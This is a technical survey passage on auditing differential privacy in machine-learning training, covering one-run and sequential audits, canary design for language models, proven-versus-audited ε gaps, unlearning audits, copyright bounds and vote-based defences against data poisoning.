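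Although the canaries share one model, the auditor can treat m guesses almost like m independent trials, because an independent coin flip decided whether each canary was included. Treating the canaries as a single group would require dividing the result by m, which leaves almost nothing. Before the attacker sees the model, the odds that a given canary was in the data are even. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, seeing the model can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for an attacker who knows all the other coins. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of whether the other guesses were right. So the attacker is no more likely to get k or more guesses right than a coin with that bias is to land heads k or more times in m flips. A small δ adds a correction to this bound.

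If 800 of 1,000 guesses are right, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is 77.8%, so ε is at least ln(0.778/0.222), or 1.25. The number of guesses caps this lower bound at 5.8 for 1,000 guesses and 7.4 for 5,000, even if every guess is right.

Steinke and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an attacker who saw every training step. Each canary was a gradient with its own non-zero coordinate. For proven ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The researchers tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result without correcting for that choice, although an extension of their theorem can account for it.

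### What a single run misses

With enough runs, the right datasets and the best attack, a many-run audit gets as close as desired to the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* proves that a one-run audit can't always do this, even with the best possible canaries and guesses. It gives three algorithms with an infinite ε that a one-run audit would barely notice:

- One algorithm picks a record at random and publishes it. The auditor learns one coin for certain and nothing about the others, so over many guesses their accuracy falls towards 50%.
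- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise outputs nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is ½ + p/2, which is 50.5% if p is 1%.
- A third reveals only whether the number of included canaries is odd or even. An attacker who knows all the other coins can work out the last one, but the auditor knows none of them and can only guess at random.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker who knows everything else can learn about the most exposed record from the most revealing output. The one-run audit measures something closer to what an attacker with partial knowledge can learn about typical canaries from a typical output. The auditor can partly make up for measuring typical canaries by declining to guess about the less exposed ones. The paper proves that a one-run audit is tight exactly when the number of canaries that leak close to the worst-case amount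 grows without limit.

The main obstacle in DP-SGD is the third problem, which the paper calls interference. Training adds up the gradients of many canaries, and each one partly hides the others. Giving every canary its own coordinate removes the interference but limits how many canaries fit. In an experiment with 1,000 coordinates, 100 steps and a proven ε of 2, one canary per coordinate gave an average lower bound of 0.49. Eight per coordinate gave 0.62, because the auditor could pick the 100 guesses from a larger pool. Adding still more canaries eventually reduced the bound.

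The paper also proposes an adaptive audit, which reveals the true answer after each guess so that the auditor can subtract that canary's effect. In a simplified one-step test, the ordinary audit's bound fell once there were more than five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive audit's bound kept rising.

### Using the shape of the noise

Much of the remaining loss comes from turning each score into a right or wrong guess. Suppose the Gaussian noise in a training run gives μ = 1, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10^-5. The best guesser then has to choose between two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, and is right 69% of the time. The one-run formula converts this accuracy into a lower bound on ε of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8, and more canaries don't raise it. The formula allows for an algorithm that leaks the full permitted amount on every output, but Gaussian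 noise does so only rarely. Guessing only on extreme scores recovers part of the difference but leaves fewer guesses.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, treat each coin as a bit that the auditor tries to receive through a noisy channel, and use trade-off functions to get tighter bounds. They also give two conditions under which one run can suffice. The algorithm must draw on at least as many independent sources of noise as there are canaries, and there must be enough canaries for the averages to stabilize. An algorithm that adds noise to a single number fails the first condition, so auditing it takes many runs. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) extends tight one-run results to algorithms with δ above zero, which includes those with Gaussian noise.

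*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does not use guesses. For each canary, the auditor adds up the readings from all T training steps and divides by √T. The scores of absent canaries follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and those of included canaries approach a normal distribution centred on √T × qC, where q is the chance of entering a batch and C is the clipping limit. In one of the paper's settings, with 2,500 steps and q = 0.0819, the two centres were about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates both distributions, finds every pair of distributions compatible with the scores at 95% confidence, and reports the lowest ε that any of these pairs gives.

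The experiment used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries and an attacker who saw every training step. Across the values of ε tested, the audit's lower bound was 63% to 84% of the proven upper bound. For a proven ε of 8, the audit gave a lower bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for a one-run audit based on trade-off functions and 3.33 for the method of Steinke and colleagues. Its lower bound with 100 canaries was higher than the other two methods' bounds with nearly 2,500.

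The higher figure again depends on a model of the noise. Agrawal and colleagues assume that ordinary training examples contribute nothing in the canary's direction and that the canary's gradient always has the maximum length. The first assumption fitted their data well except in the extreme tails, where they had few scores. But ε at δ = 10^-5 depends on those tails. They calculate that the normal approximation is off by only about 2 × 10^-8 there, but this calculation relies on the same two assumptions.

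The table compares four audits of training runs with a proven ε of 8. The first used pictures of clothing, and the others used CIFAR-10.

| Audit | Models trained | Attacker sees | Relies on a model of the noise | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, 2020 | 2,000 per setting | Final model | No | 1.9 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | Every step | Yes | 5.8 |
| Steinke and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | Every step | No | 3.5 |
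| Agrawal and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | Every step | Yes | 6.65 |

Annamalai and colleagues say an audit should be efficient, tight and end-to-end (testing the whole program as developers will run it). None of the DP-SGD audits in their 2025 survey achieved all three. For example, the two-run audit inserts its own gradients and usually puts the canary in every batch, so it would miss an error in how the program selects its batches.

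### Stopping early

All these audits fix the number of observations in advance. Too few observations leave the result inconclusive, and too many waste computation. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) lets the auditor check the evidence after every observation and stop as soon as it is strong enough.

Their test works like a series of bets against a claimed ε. The auditor starts with a stake of K = 1 and repeatedly draws one output X from the algorithm with the canary and one output Y without it. After each pair, they multiply K by

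1 + λ(f(X) − f(Y) − τ).

The function f scores the outputs, and the auditor improves it using earlier pairs. The number λ is the size of the bet, and τ is the largest average difference in scores that the claimed ε allows. If the claim is true, K doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If K reaches 20, the auditor can therefore stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the true ε is higher than claimed.

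In the paper's experiments, this reduced the number of samples needed to detect a violation from 50,000 to a few hundred. For DP-SGD, the test found violations before a single training run had finished. The test is much less sensitive when the claimed ε is large. The threshold τ equals √2 × (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)), which is about 0.65 for ε = 1 and 1.413 for ε = 8. The difference can never exceed √2, or about 1.414, so at ε = 8 the test can detect a violation only if the two sets of outputs are almost perfectly distinguishable.

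### Canaries for language models

A canary for a language model is a piece of text, and its score is usually the probability the model gives it. An ordinary sentence makes a poor canary because a good model can predict much of it without having seen it. Random text works better, and it also lets the auditor calculate the false positive rate instead of estimating it.

Suppose the canary is "The access code is" followed by nine random digits. The auditor ranks all one billion possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. A model that never saw the canary ranks the right code first with probability one in a billion, so the auditor needs no comparison runs. If a model that trained on the canary ranks it first, the 95% lower limit on the TPR is 5%, from one success in one trial. If δ is tiny, ε is then at least ln(0.05/10^-9), or 17.7. This is far above the caps in the earlier table,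 which apply when the auditor has to estimate the false positive rate by counting.

A model with a small ε will almost never rank the right code first, so the auditor needs an easier criterion for success, chosen before training. One option is to require only that the right code rank in the top tenth. The false positive rate is then exactly 10%, and an ε of 2 allows a true positive rate of up to 74%. Estimating the true positive rate still takes many trials.

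The coin method can supply those trials in one run. For a model like VaultGemma, whose guarantee compares a 1,024-token sequence with a blank, the auditor could write 1,000 sequences and flip a coin for each to decide whether the model trains on the sequence or a blank. With an ε of 2, up to about 88% of the guesses about the flips could be right. If only 550 of the 1,000 were right, the audit would show an ε of at least 0.09. The auditor has to flip the coins before training, so this method can't test a finished model unless its developers randomly held back some records.

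Text canaries are harder to use than inserted gradients. If many canaries begin with the same words, the model learns that opening from all of them, so the score should use only the random part. A text's gradient also depends on the model's current weights, so its effect can change during training. When Nasr and colleagues used images as canaries, the first 250 steps gave a higher lower bound than all 2,500 steps.

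## What the gap between the two privacy numbers shows

A private training run can come with two values of ε, a proven upper bound and an audited lower bound. Part of the gap between them can remain even when researchers know the leakage exactly, so the gap is not a reliable measure of how much is still unknown.

### Four parts of the gap

Suppose an audit's attacker sees only the final model, while the attacker in the standard proof sees every intermediate model. Let ε_all be the true leakage to the proof's attacker, ε_final the true leakage to the audit's attacker, and ε_attack the value that the auditor's particular attack would show with unlimited trials. The gap is then the sum of four differences.

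| Part of the gap | Difference | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Loose proof | proven ε − ε_all | A better proof for the same attacker |
| Stronger attacker in the proof | ε_all − ε_final | A separate proof for the weaker attacker |
| Weak attack | ε_final − ε_attack | A better canary, dataset or test |
| Too few trials | ε_attack − audited ε | More trained models |

ε_all and ε_final are two separate quantities, so the difference between them would remain the same even if researchers knew both exactly. A loose proof, a weak attack or too few trials, by contrast, leaves researchers uncertain about the true value of a single quantity.

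The earlier example of a 100-step run with σ = 10 shows how the parts add up. Rényi accounting gives an ε of 5.3, and the true value is 4.4. Suppose the gradient of the auditor's canary is only 80% of the maximum length at every step. With unlimited trials, the attack would give an ε of 3.4. With 1,000 models of each kind and the Gaussian formula, the auditor would typically report about 2.6. Of the 2.7 gap, 0.9 comes from the loose proof, 1.0 from the weak attack and 0.8 from too few trials. The difference between attackers adds nothing, because every batch contains the whole dataset, and hiding the intermediate models gives no general protection in that case.

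Nobody knows the true values in practice, so researchers learn about the split by changing one thing at a time. *Beyond Membership* (2025) recounts that, for DP-SGD, Jayaraman and Evans found a large gap in 2019, and Nasr and others had nearly closed it by 2021 with stronger attackers and a worst-case dataset. Much of the early gap therefore came from weaker attacks and attackers, and little from a loose proof.

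### A small gap with large leakage

Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a proven ε of 1. Their audit gave 0.08, a gap of 0.92. They also retrained only the last layer of a larger image classifier, with a proven ε of 10. According to their results section, that audit gave 9.33, a gap of 0.67.

The retrained classifier has a smaller gap than the digit network but is far less private. Its audit shows that one record can make some outcome about 11,000 times as likely, while the proof for the digit network rules out anything much above 2.7 times. (The paper's introduction gives a lower bound of 8.30 for the retrained classifier, which would widen the gap to 1.7 and still show a ratio of about 4,000.) A small gap means that researchers know the leakage well, but a reader needs the upper bound itself to judge whether a model is safe.

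### What the attacker sees and inserts

Modi and colleagues classify attackers by whether they see every step of training or only the final model, and by whether they insert gradients or ordinary training examples. The standard proof covers an attacker who sees every step and inserts gradients. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker who sees every step but inserts examples fits federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and exchange updates. Someone who downloads a published model sees only the final weights.

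| Attacker inserts | Attacker sees | How close audits come |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Every step | Nearly match the proof on worst-case data; 5.8 out of 8 on CIFAR-10 |
| Examples | Every step | No match among the audits that Cebere and colleagues surveyed |
| Gradients | Final model | Match if the attacker inserts a gradient at every step; fall short otherwise |
| Examples | Final model | 6.48 out of 10 on MNIST and 4.96 out of 10 on CIFAR-10, with chosen starting weights |

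The results for gradients and the final model come from *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot. Their attacker picks one of the network's weights before training, inserts a gradient of maximum length that affects only that weight, and checks after training how far the weight has moved. With an insertion at each of 250 steps and 5,000 trained models per audit, the audit matched the proven ε on two CIFAR-10 classifiers. These had about 62,000 and 11 million weights, so ordinary examples barely moved any single one. On a network with only 68 weights, picking the weight at random gave a lower bound below the proven ε, and the attacker had to simulate training first to find a weight that moved little.

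The audited ε was also below the proven ε when the attacker inserted the gradient only at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step. The steps in between add noise to the chosen weight, which partly hides the insertion. The proof does not count this noise as protection, because later gradients could depend on the insertion and so preserve its signal. Cebere and colleagues designed a loss function that makes later gradients do this. After a single insertion, every later gradient has the maximum size, and its direction depends on which side of a threshold the weight lies. With batches that were large relative to the noise, the audited ε again matched the proven ε. With small batches, it settled between zero and the proven value.

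Annamalai showed that no better bound for the final model can hold for every loss function, but according to Cebere and colleagues, the construction used to show this implicitly assumes large batches. Hiding the intermediate models may therefore protect privacy when batches are small, which would make ε_final lower than ε_all. The experiments by Cebere and colleagues support this but do not prove an upper bound.

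Annamalai and De Cristofaro studied the attacker in the table's last row, who plants one blank image and chooses the starting weights. The attacker gets these weights by first training the network on similar public data, so that ordinary images produce small gradients and the blank image stands out. On MNIST with a proven ε of 10, this halved the average gradient and raised the audited ε from 3.41 to 6.48. On CIFAR-10, it raised the audited ε from 0.69 to 4.96. The proof did not change, so the increases came entirely from the better attack.

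On MNIST, the same method gave a lower bound of only 0.54 at a proven ε of 2, and 1.89 at a proven ε of 4. The researchers attribute the gap at low ε to the small number of models, 200 per audit. They used the whole dataset in every batch, and leave open whether such an audit can be tight with random batches.

### An estimate for the final model

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate ε_final by assuming that the loss is linear. Under this assumption, an example's gradient stays the same throughout training, whatever the current weights are. The final model is then just the starting weights plus a sum of gradients and noise. Along the direction of the canary's gradient, and with the clipping limit as the unit of length, the attacker sees a draw from one of two distributions:

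- without the canary, N(0, σ²T)
- with the canary, Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

As before, T is the number of steps, σ is the noise multiplier, and q is the chance that an example enters a batch. The binomial term counts how many batches included the canary. Software can calculate the ε between these two distributions exactly.

VaultGemma's settings show how much difference the intermediate models can make. A given training sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches, and each time it could shift the sum of gradients by up to 1 unit, against noise with a standard deviation of 0.614. By the final model, the sequence's shifts add up to at most about 4, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194. If the loss were linear and every step had the same size, ε_final would be about 0.1, compared with the proven 2.0.

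Steinke and colleagues compared their heuristic with audits of the final model. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on a collection of conversations. The Gemma 2 canaries used tokens that did not appear in those conversations.

| Model | Batch size | Proven ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
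| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

For Gemma 2, smaller batches raised the proven ε from 8 to 26, while the other two values barely changed. If the heuristic is right, about 20 of the 24 points in the last row's gap come from the difference between attackers, not from uncertainty about what the published model leaks.

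The heuristic is not a proof for neural networks, because their losses are not linear. No attack on ordinary training data gave a higher ε, but Steinke and colleagues constructed cases in which the heuristic is too low. In a three-step example with a regulariser, a term that pulls the weights towards zero, the true ε was at least 2.274, but the heuristic gave 2.222. In a more extreme example, malicious training data made the final weights store a record of every step, and the audit reached the full proven ε. They consider such cases unlikely in practice and recommend the heuristic for choosing training settings and as a target for better proofs and attacks.

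Their experiments also show that an attacker who can insert gradients but sees only the final model is not always stronger than one who plants images. On ordinary data, planted images gave higher audited values than inserted gradients. Cebere and colleagues found the opposite, but their attacker knew which examples were in each batch. More generally, a gradient fixed before training stays the same as the model changes, while a planted image produces a new gradient at every step.

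### A filter that lowers only the audited value

Modi and colleagues propose that developers reduce the audited ε as a goal in its own right. They add a filter to DP-SGD that, in their main image experiments, scores each training example by the largest coordinate of its clipped gradient. In each pass through the data, the filter drops the five highest-scoring examples of every class for the rest of training. Over 100 passes, it drops 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

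The filter leaves the proven ε unchanged because an example's score depends only on that example and the current model, which is already private. Suppose four examples have scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the canary has a score of 8. Dropping the top two leaves the examples with scores 4 and 2 if the canary was absent, and 7, 4 and 2 if present. The two filtered datasets still differ in one record. Modi and colleagues prove that this always holds, so the usual limit applies to every later step.

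On MNIST with a proven ε of 10, the filter reduced the audited value for a blank image from 3.71 to 0 with 400 models, and from 4.01 to 0.09 with 1,000. Test accuracy fell from 98.6% to 97.9%. The audited value fell from 3.46 to 0 with the canary that Jagielski and colleagues designed, and from 2.45 to 0.69 with a mislabelled digit. Other versions of the filter did less well. On CIFAR-10, six of the ten methods tested for scoring examples left an audited ε above 1.

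The filter widened the gap on MNIST from about 6 to 10, although the proof was no weaker. Modi and colleagues suggest that the filter may have reduced the leakage, or that current audits may miss leakage that better ones would detect.

The filter could plausibly produce a real reduction, because an example it drops no longer affects training directly, and later noise can hide what remains of that example's influence. The filter also withstood an attack that uses only a model's predicted labels. This attack detected 28.5% of canaries, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, in models with an earlier defence that disguises the model's confidence. It detected 0.95% in models trained with the filter but without differential privacy.

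The audit may have a blind spot because auditors choose canaries that stand out, and the filter removes examples that stand out. A canary with less conspicuous gradients might survive and still leak. Modi and colleagues tried to build one by repeatedly adjusting an image to keep its gradient below the filter's threshold. The best version lasted about 17 of the 100 passes on average before the filter dropped it, and its audited ε was 0. But the test was weak, because even without the filter the adjusted image gave an audited ε of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original image. They also judged each image by the model's loss before training, because optimising the loss after training took too much computation.

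Attackers who could insert gradients got past the filter. In one test, the attacker inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to avoid removal, and the audit gave 27.26 both with and without the filter. In another, the attacker inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction to cancel them. The filter removed the larger gradients but left the smaller ones, which raised the audited value from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures measure the combined effect of hundreds of records, so they do not contradict the proven ε of 10 for one record. By the Gaussian formula, 27.26 is also about the highest value that an audit with 200 models of each kind can give, so the attack was essentially perfect, and equal values with and without the filter could hide a difference. The researchers could not reproduce the cancelling attack with planted inputs because they could not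 control the size of the gradients throughout training.

The filter cannot lower the worst-case leakage by much against the attacker in the standard proof, who may choose the other records as well as the canary. This attacker can include many records whose gradients each lie along a single coordinate, and spread the canary's gradient over several other coordinates. The canary's gradient then has the maximum length, but its largest coordinate is smaller than theirs, so the filter drops the other records first and the canary leaks as before.

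For planted images and the final model, the experiments show that most of the canaries tested leak less. They don't show whether the maximum leakage over all possible canaries has fallen, and ε depends on that maximum. The filter protects the examples it removes, but the audits may be missing examples it keeps, so both explanations can be partly right.

The drop from 3.71 to 0 also depends on two shortcuts that can inflate an audit's result: choosing the threshold on the same models being audited, and assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve. When Modi and colleagues avoided both, the result for the unfiltered MNIST network was only 0.07 to 0.67, depending on how they divided the 400 models, and the result for the filtered network was 0. With 1,000 models, the result for the unfiltered network was 0.13 to 1.16.

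The filter can also remove minority groups. In a version of MNIST where 0.5% of each class had an unusual colour, it dropped every example with that colour. When the unusual colour made up 25% of each class, it dropped 3% to 4% of those examples.

### What to publish with the two numbers

Readers can interpret a pair of privacy numbers only if the developer also states:

- **The record and δ.** Both numbers should use the same δ, the same protected record and the same definition of neighbouring datasets.
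- **Both attackers.** The developer should state what each attacker sees and may insert, and whether the audit's attacker chose the data or the starting weights.
- **The batches.** Developers who shuffle their data often quote the limit for independent random sampling, as Modi and colleagues note, and the upper number is then only an estimate.
- **The audit's statistics.** These include the number of models or canaries, the confidence level and the highest ε the audit could have reported. Readers also need to know whether the auditor chose the threshold on separate models or assumed Gaussian noise.
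- **Any defence against audits.** If training includes something like the filter, the developer should report attacks designed with knowledge of it.

For the unfiltered MNIST network, adding or removing one image gives an ε of at most 10 at δ = 10^-5, even for an attacker who sees every training step. An audit with 400 models estimates an ε of 3.71 for an attacker who plants a blank image and sees only the final model. If the auditor uses half of those models only to choose the threshold and drops the Gaussian assumption, the lower bound is 0.18.

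## Reconstruction, copying, unlearning and poisoned data

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the output distribution of training. Researchers bound three other harms with the same kind of comparison. If an attack almost never succeeds in a harmless reference case, it can't succeed often in a real case with a similar distribution.

| Harm | What the attacker sees | What the proof compares it with |
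|---|---|---|
| Detecting a record | Training with the record | Training without it |
| Rebuilding a record | Training with the record | Training without it |
| Recovering deleted data | A model after unlearning | A model retrained without the data |
| Copying a protected work | The model's answer to a prompt | The answer of a model that never had access to the work |

The main proofs about poisoned training data count votes instead.

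### Rebuilding a training example

An attacker may already know that a photograph was in the training data and want to read the number plate in it. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) assume this attacker has every other training example, the noisy gradients from every step, and a list of n equally likely candidates for the missing example. For a plate with four unknown digits, n is 10,000. The harm quantity is the probability that the attacker picks the right candidate.

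If the training run never used the example, the attacker could only guess and would be right with probability 1/n. The proof considers every set of outputs that has at most this probability without the example, and finds the highest probability that any such set can have with it. That value is the upper bound. When every batch contains the whole dataset, it equals

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/n) + √T/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. In the earlier example of 100 steps with σ = 10, the last term is 1 and ε is about 4.4. An attacker with ten candidates is then right at most 39% of the time, and one with 10,000 candidates at most 0.33% of the time. Simply multiplying the 10% chance of a blind guess by e^4.4 would give a vacuous bound above 100%.

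The matching attack subtracts the known examples' gradients from each noisy sum. It then computes each candidate's gradient, measures how well it aligns with the remainder, adds up these scores over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the ten candidates in the example have perpendicular gradients of maximum length, this attack is right about 34% of the time. The bound is higher because it uses the best possible guessing rule for each candidate separately. Those rules sometimes select two candidates at once, but the attacker can name only one.

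Hayes and colleagues reported an attack-derived lower bound and a proven upper bound for the same models. They retrained the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ε values of 1, 10 and 100, and the lower bound came close to the upper bound each time. An older upper bound based on Rényi accounting was vacuous at 10 and 100. In tests on handwritten digits, the gap between the lower and upper bounds widened for large ε and long lists of candidates.

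They also found that ε alone doesn't determine how easily an attacker can rebuild an example. They compared 100-step training runs, adjusting the noise to the batch size so that ε was always 4. When each example had a 1% chance of entering a batch, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When the chance was 99%, the bound was 35% and the success rate was 32%. A developer who mainly fears reconstruction should therefore calculate its probability directly.

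For random batches, the researchers estimate the upper bound by simulation, so it has a small sampling error. The bound may also be far too high for realistic attackers. When the attacker had no list of candidates, their best attack began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An attack that used only the final model did much worse.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a lower bound on the attacker's reconstruction error, which puts an upper bound on the harm. The calculation uses the batch sampling rate, the noise and a sample of data from the same distribution as the training records. Developers can also choose a level of protection and calculate the noise needed to reach it.

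### Deleted data

Deleting a record from a dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Retraining from scratch without the record does, but takes a lot of compute. A developer can reduce this by training several models on separate parts of the data and retraining only those that used the deleted record. Other *unlearning* algorithms adjust the existing model instead.

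Certified unlearning requires the adjusted model to be almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. For every set E of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model ∈ E] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. The harm quantity is the smallest ε for which this is true for every set of records that someone might ask to delete. As Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training*, differentially private training provides such a guarantee by itself, though often at a heavy cost in accuracy.

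*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) adapts the one-run privacy audit to this definition. The auditor divides some data into groups and randomly chooses half of them. The model trains on the chosen groups and then unlearns them, but never trains on the others. The auditor examines the unlearned model, guesses which groups it trained on, and then repeats the whole process several times.

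With six groups there are 20 possible choices, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. Any two unlearned models are each within ε of the same retrained model, so they are within 2ε of each other. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the auditor can name the correct choice at most e²/(e² + 19), or 28%, of the time. A reliably higher success rate would show that ε is above 1.

The audits covered methods with and without a valid proof. The CIFAR-100 rows below are for a small model that sorts photographs into 100 categories, and the cubic-loss rows are for a model with a single weight.

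| Unlearning method | Test | Proven ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping the weights and adding noise | CIFAR-100 | Up to 100,000 | About 0 |
| One corrected step plus noise | Cubic loss | 1 | 0.39 |
| One corrected step plus noise | Cubic loss | 10 | 2.5 |
| Correction based on the loss's curvature | CIFAR-100 | No valid proof | 142.5 |
| Further training on the remaining data | CIFAR-100 | None | 81.5 |
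| Training to increase the error on deleted data | CIFAR-100 | None | 79.5 |

The two numbers in the first row barely constrain the true ε, because a limit of 100,000 is vacuous and an audit that finds nothing may be weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used the cubic loss because it is mathematically simple enough to allow a closer comparison. With that loss, the audited ε rose with the proven ε until the audited value reached 10.2, the maximum possible for an audit with 100,000 trials in each condition.

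The proof for the curvature-based method assumes a convex loss, which has no separate local minima. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the high audited value doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show how badly the method can fail when a developer ignores the assumption. The value of 142.5 is for removing 2,250 images at once, so it isn't comparable with an ε for one record. If all the images contributed equally, it would be about 0.06 per image.

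The results also depend heavily on the data. When the deleted images came mostly from different categories than the rest, the curvature-based method's audited ε fell to 10. Training to increase the error on deleted data gave an audited ε of 79.5 on photographs but only 0.17 on Shakespeare's text.

The theorem behind the group-guessing audit holds only for δ = 0, while many certified methods allow a small positive δ. A high result would therefore be strong evidence against such a method's guarantee but would not strictly refute it. The definition also covers only the new model. Anyone who kept the old one can still attack it, or compare the two to learn what the developer deleted.

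### Copies of protected works

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a limit on copying in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). For each protected work c, they take a "safe" model trained without access to c. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt x and every answer y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x).

The harm quantity is the smallest k that satisfies this. If the safe model produces a certain poem with probability 2^-100 and k is 5, the real model produces it with probability at most 2^-95.

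To build such a model, the developer splits the data so that each protected work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives every answer the lower of its two probabilities, then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | First model | Second model | Lower value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 40% | 57% |
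| B | 30% | 60% | 30% | 43% |
| Protected poem | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lower values add up to 70%, so rescaling multiplies each by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Each answer is then at most 1.43 times as likely as under either original model, which gives k ≈ 0.5 for this prompt.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that this construction can still produce exact copies. The proof uses a training algorithm that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. A user who has never read a certain children's book asks for "advice in rhyme for proceeding in life". The model trained on the book always answers with its full text, while the other model gives that text a tiny but nonzero probability. The book is then the only answer that both models can give, so rescaling raises its probability to 100%. The theorem remains true, but the proven k for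 this prompt is so large that the bound is vacuous.

The limit applies to each answer separately, so a small k for every prompt doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. With k = 0.1, the real model may give one side a probability of up to 53.6%. That bias could encode one bit of the training data for each prompt. A user who repeats a prompt about 3,000 times and takes the majority answer learns the bit with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. With enough prompts, the user can recover the entire dataset.

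Differential privacy avoids this weakness because its guarantee for a model also covers the model's answers to any number of prompts. Cohen proves that differential privacy limits copying if at most one training item derives from each protected work. Let β be an upper bound on the chance that a user would copy a work by accident with a model that had no access to it. With the real model, the chance is at most about e^ε × N × β, where N is the number of protected works behind the training data. For ε = 5 and 200,000 works, this bound is about 30 million times β, so it exceeds 1 and is vacuous for a user whose β is one in a million. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical.

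Legal scholars have also objected to near access-freeness. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it elsewhere. Several critics add that developers can't realistically find every quotation and adaptation in the data needed for a large model. Cohen accepts that this problem affects differential privacy too.

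Extraction tests can give a lower bound on k. A model that never saw a random string of 20 hexadecimal digits would produce it with probability 2^-80, so if the real model reliably completes the string, k must be at least about 80. Diwan and colleagues extracted repeated passages from VaultGemma, which shows that copying happens in practice, but VaultGemma has no proven k to compare with their results. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi's VA3 attack comes closer to providing both bounds for one model. It reliably made models produce infringing outputs despite a defence based on near access-freeness. However, Cohen notes that the implementation they attacked differed from the original algorithm, so the proof may not apply to it.

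### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training examples to change what the model does later. One measure of harm is the share of test inputs the model gets wrong when an attacker can insert or delete up to r training examples, choosing the most damaging changes for each input.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits this harm by training many models on separate parts of the data and having them vote on every prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to one part based only on the example's content. Inserting or deleting one example therefore changes only one part, which can change at most one vote.

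Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph:

| | Cat | Dog | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 31 | 12 | 7 |
| After 9 poisoned examples | 22 | 21 | 7 |
| After 10 poisoned examples | 21 | 22 | 7 |

Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which cuts the lead by two. The prediction therefore stays the same after any nine insertions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion and may affect two models, so the proof covers only four alterations.

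Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and sort the examples before training, so the same data always produce the same votes and the proof doesn't need to compare probability distributions. The prediction can't change with nine or fewer poisoned examples, but the proof offers no protection from the tenth onward. Under differential privacy, the limit loosens with each poisoned example, as it does with each copy of a repeated sequence. Differential privacy protects every possible output of training, while the vote count protects a single prediction and can use the size of that prediction's lead.

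Using more models allows larger leads but leaves each model with less training data. On MNIST, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy, and the guarantee for at least half of the test images covered 448 insertions or deletions. With 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, accuracy fell to 93.4% and the guarantee rose to 509. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reached 70.2% accuracy, and half of the images were both correctly classified and provably safe against nine insertions or deletions. This ensemble gets 29.8% of images wrong without an attack, so its error rate against an attacker limited to nine changes is between 29.8% and about 50%.

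The guarantee also covers backdoors, in which the attacker poisons the data so that a trigger in a later input changes the prediction. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on a model trained on clean data.

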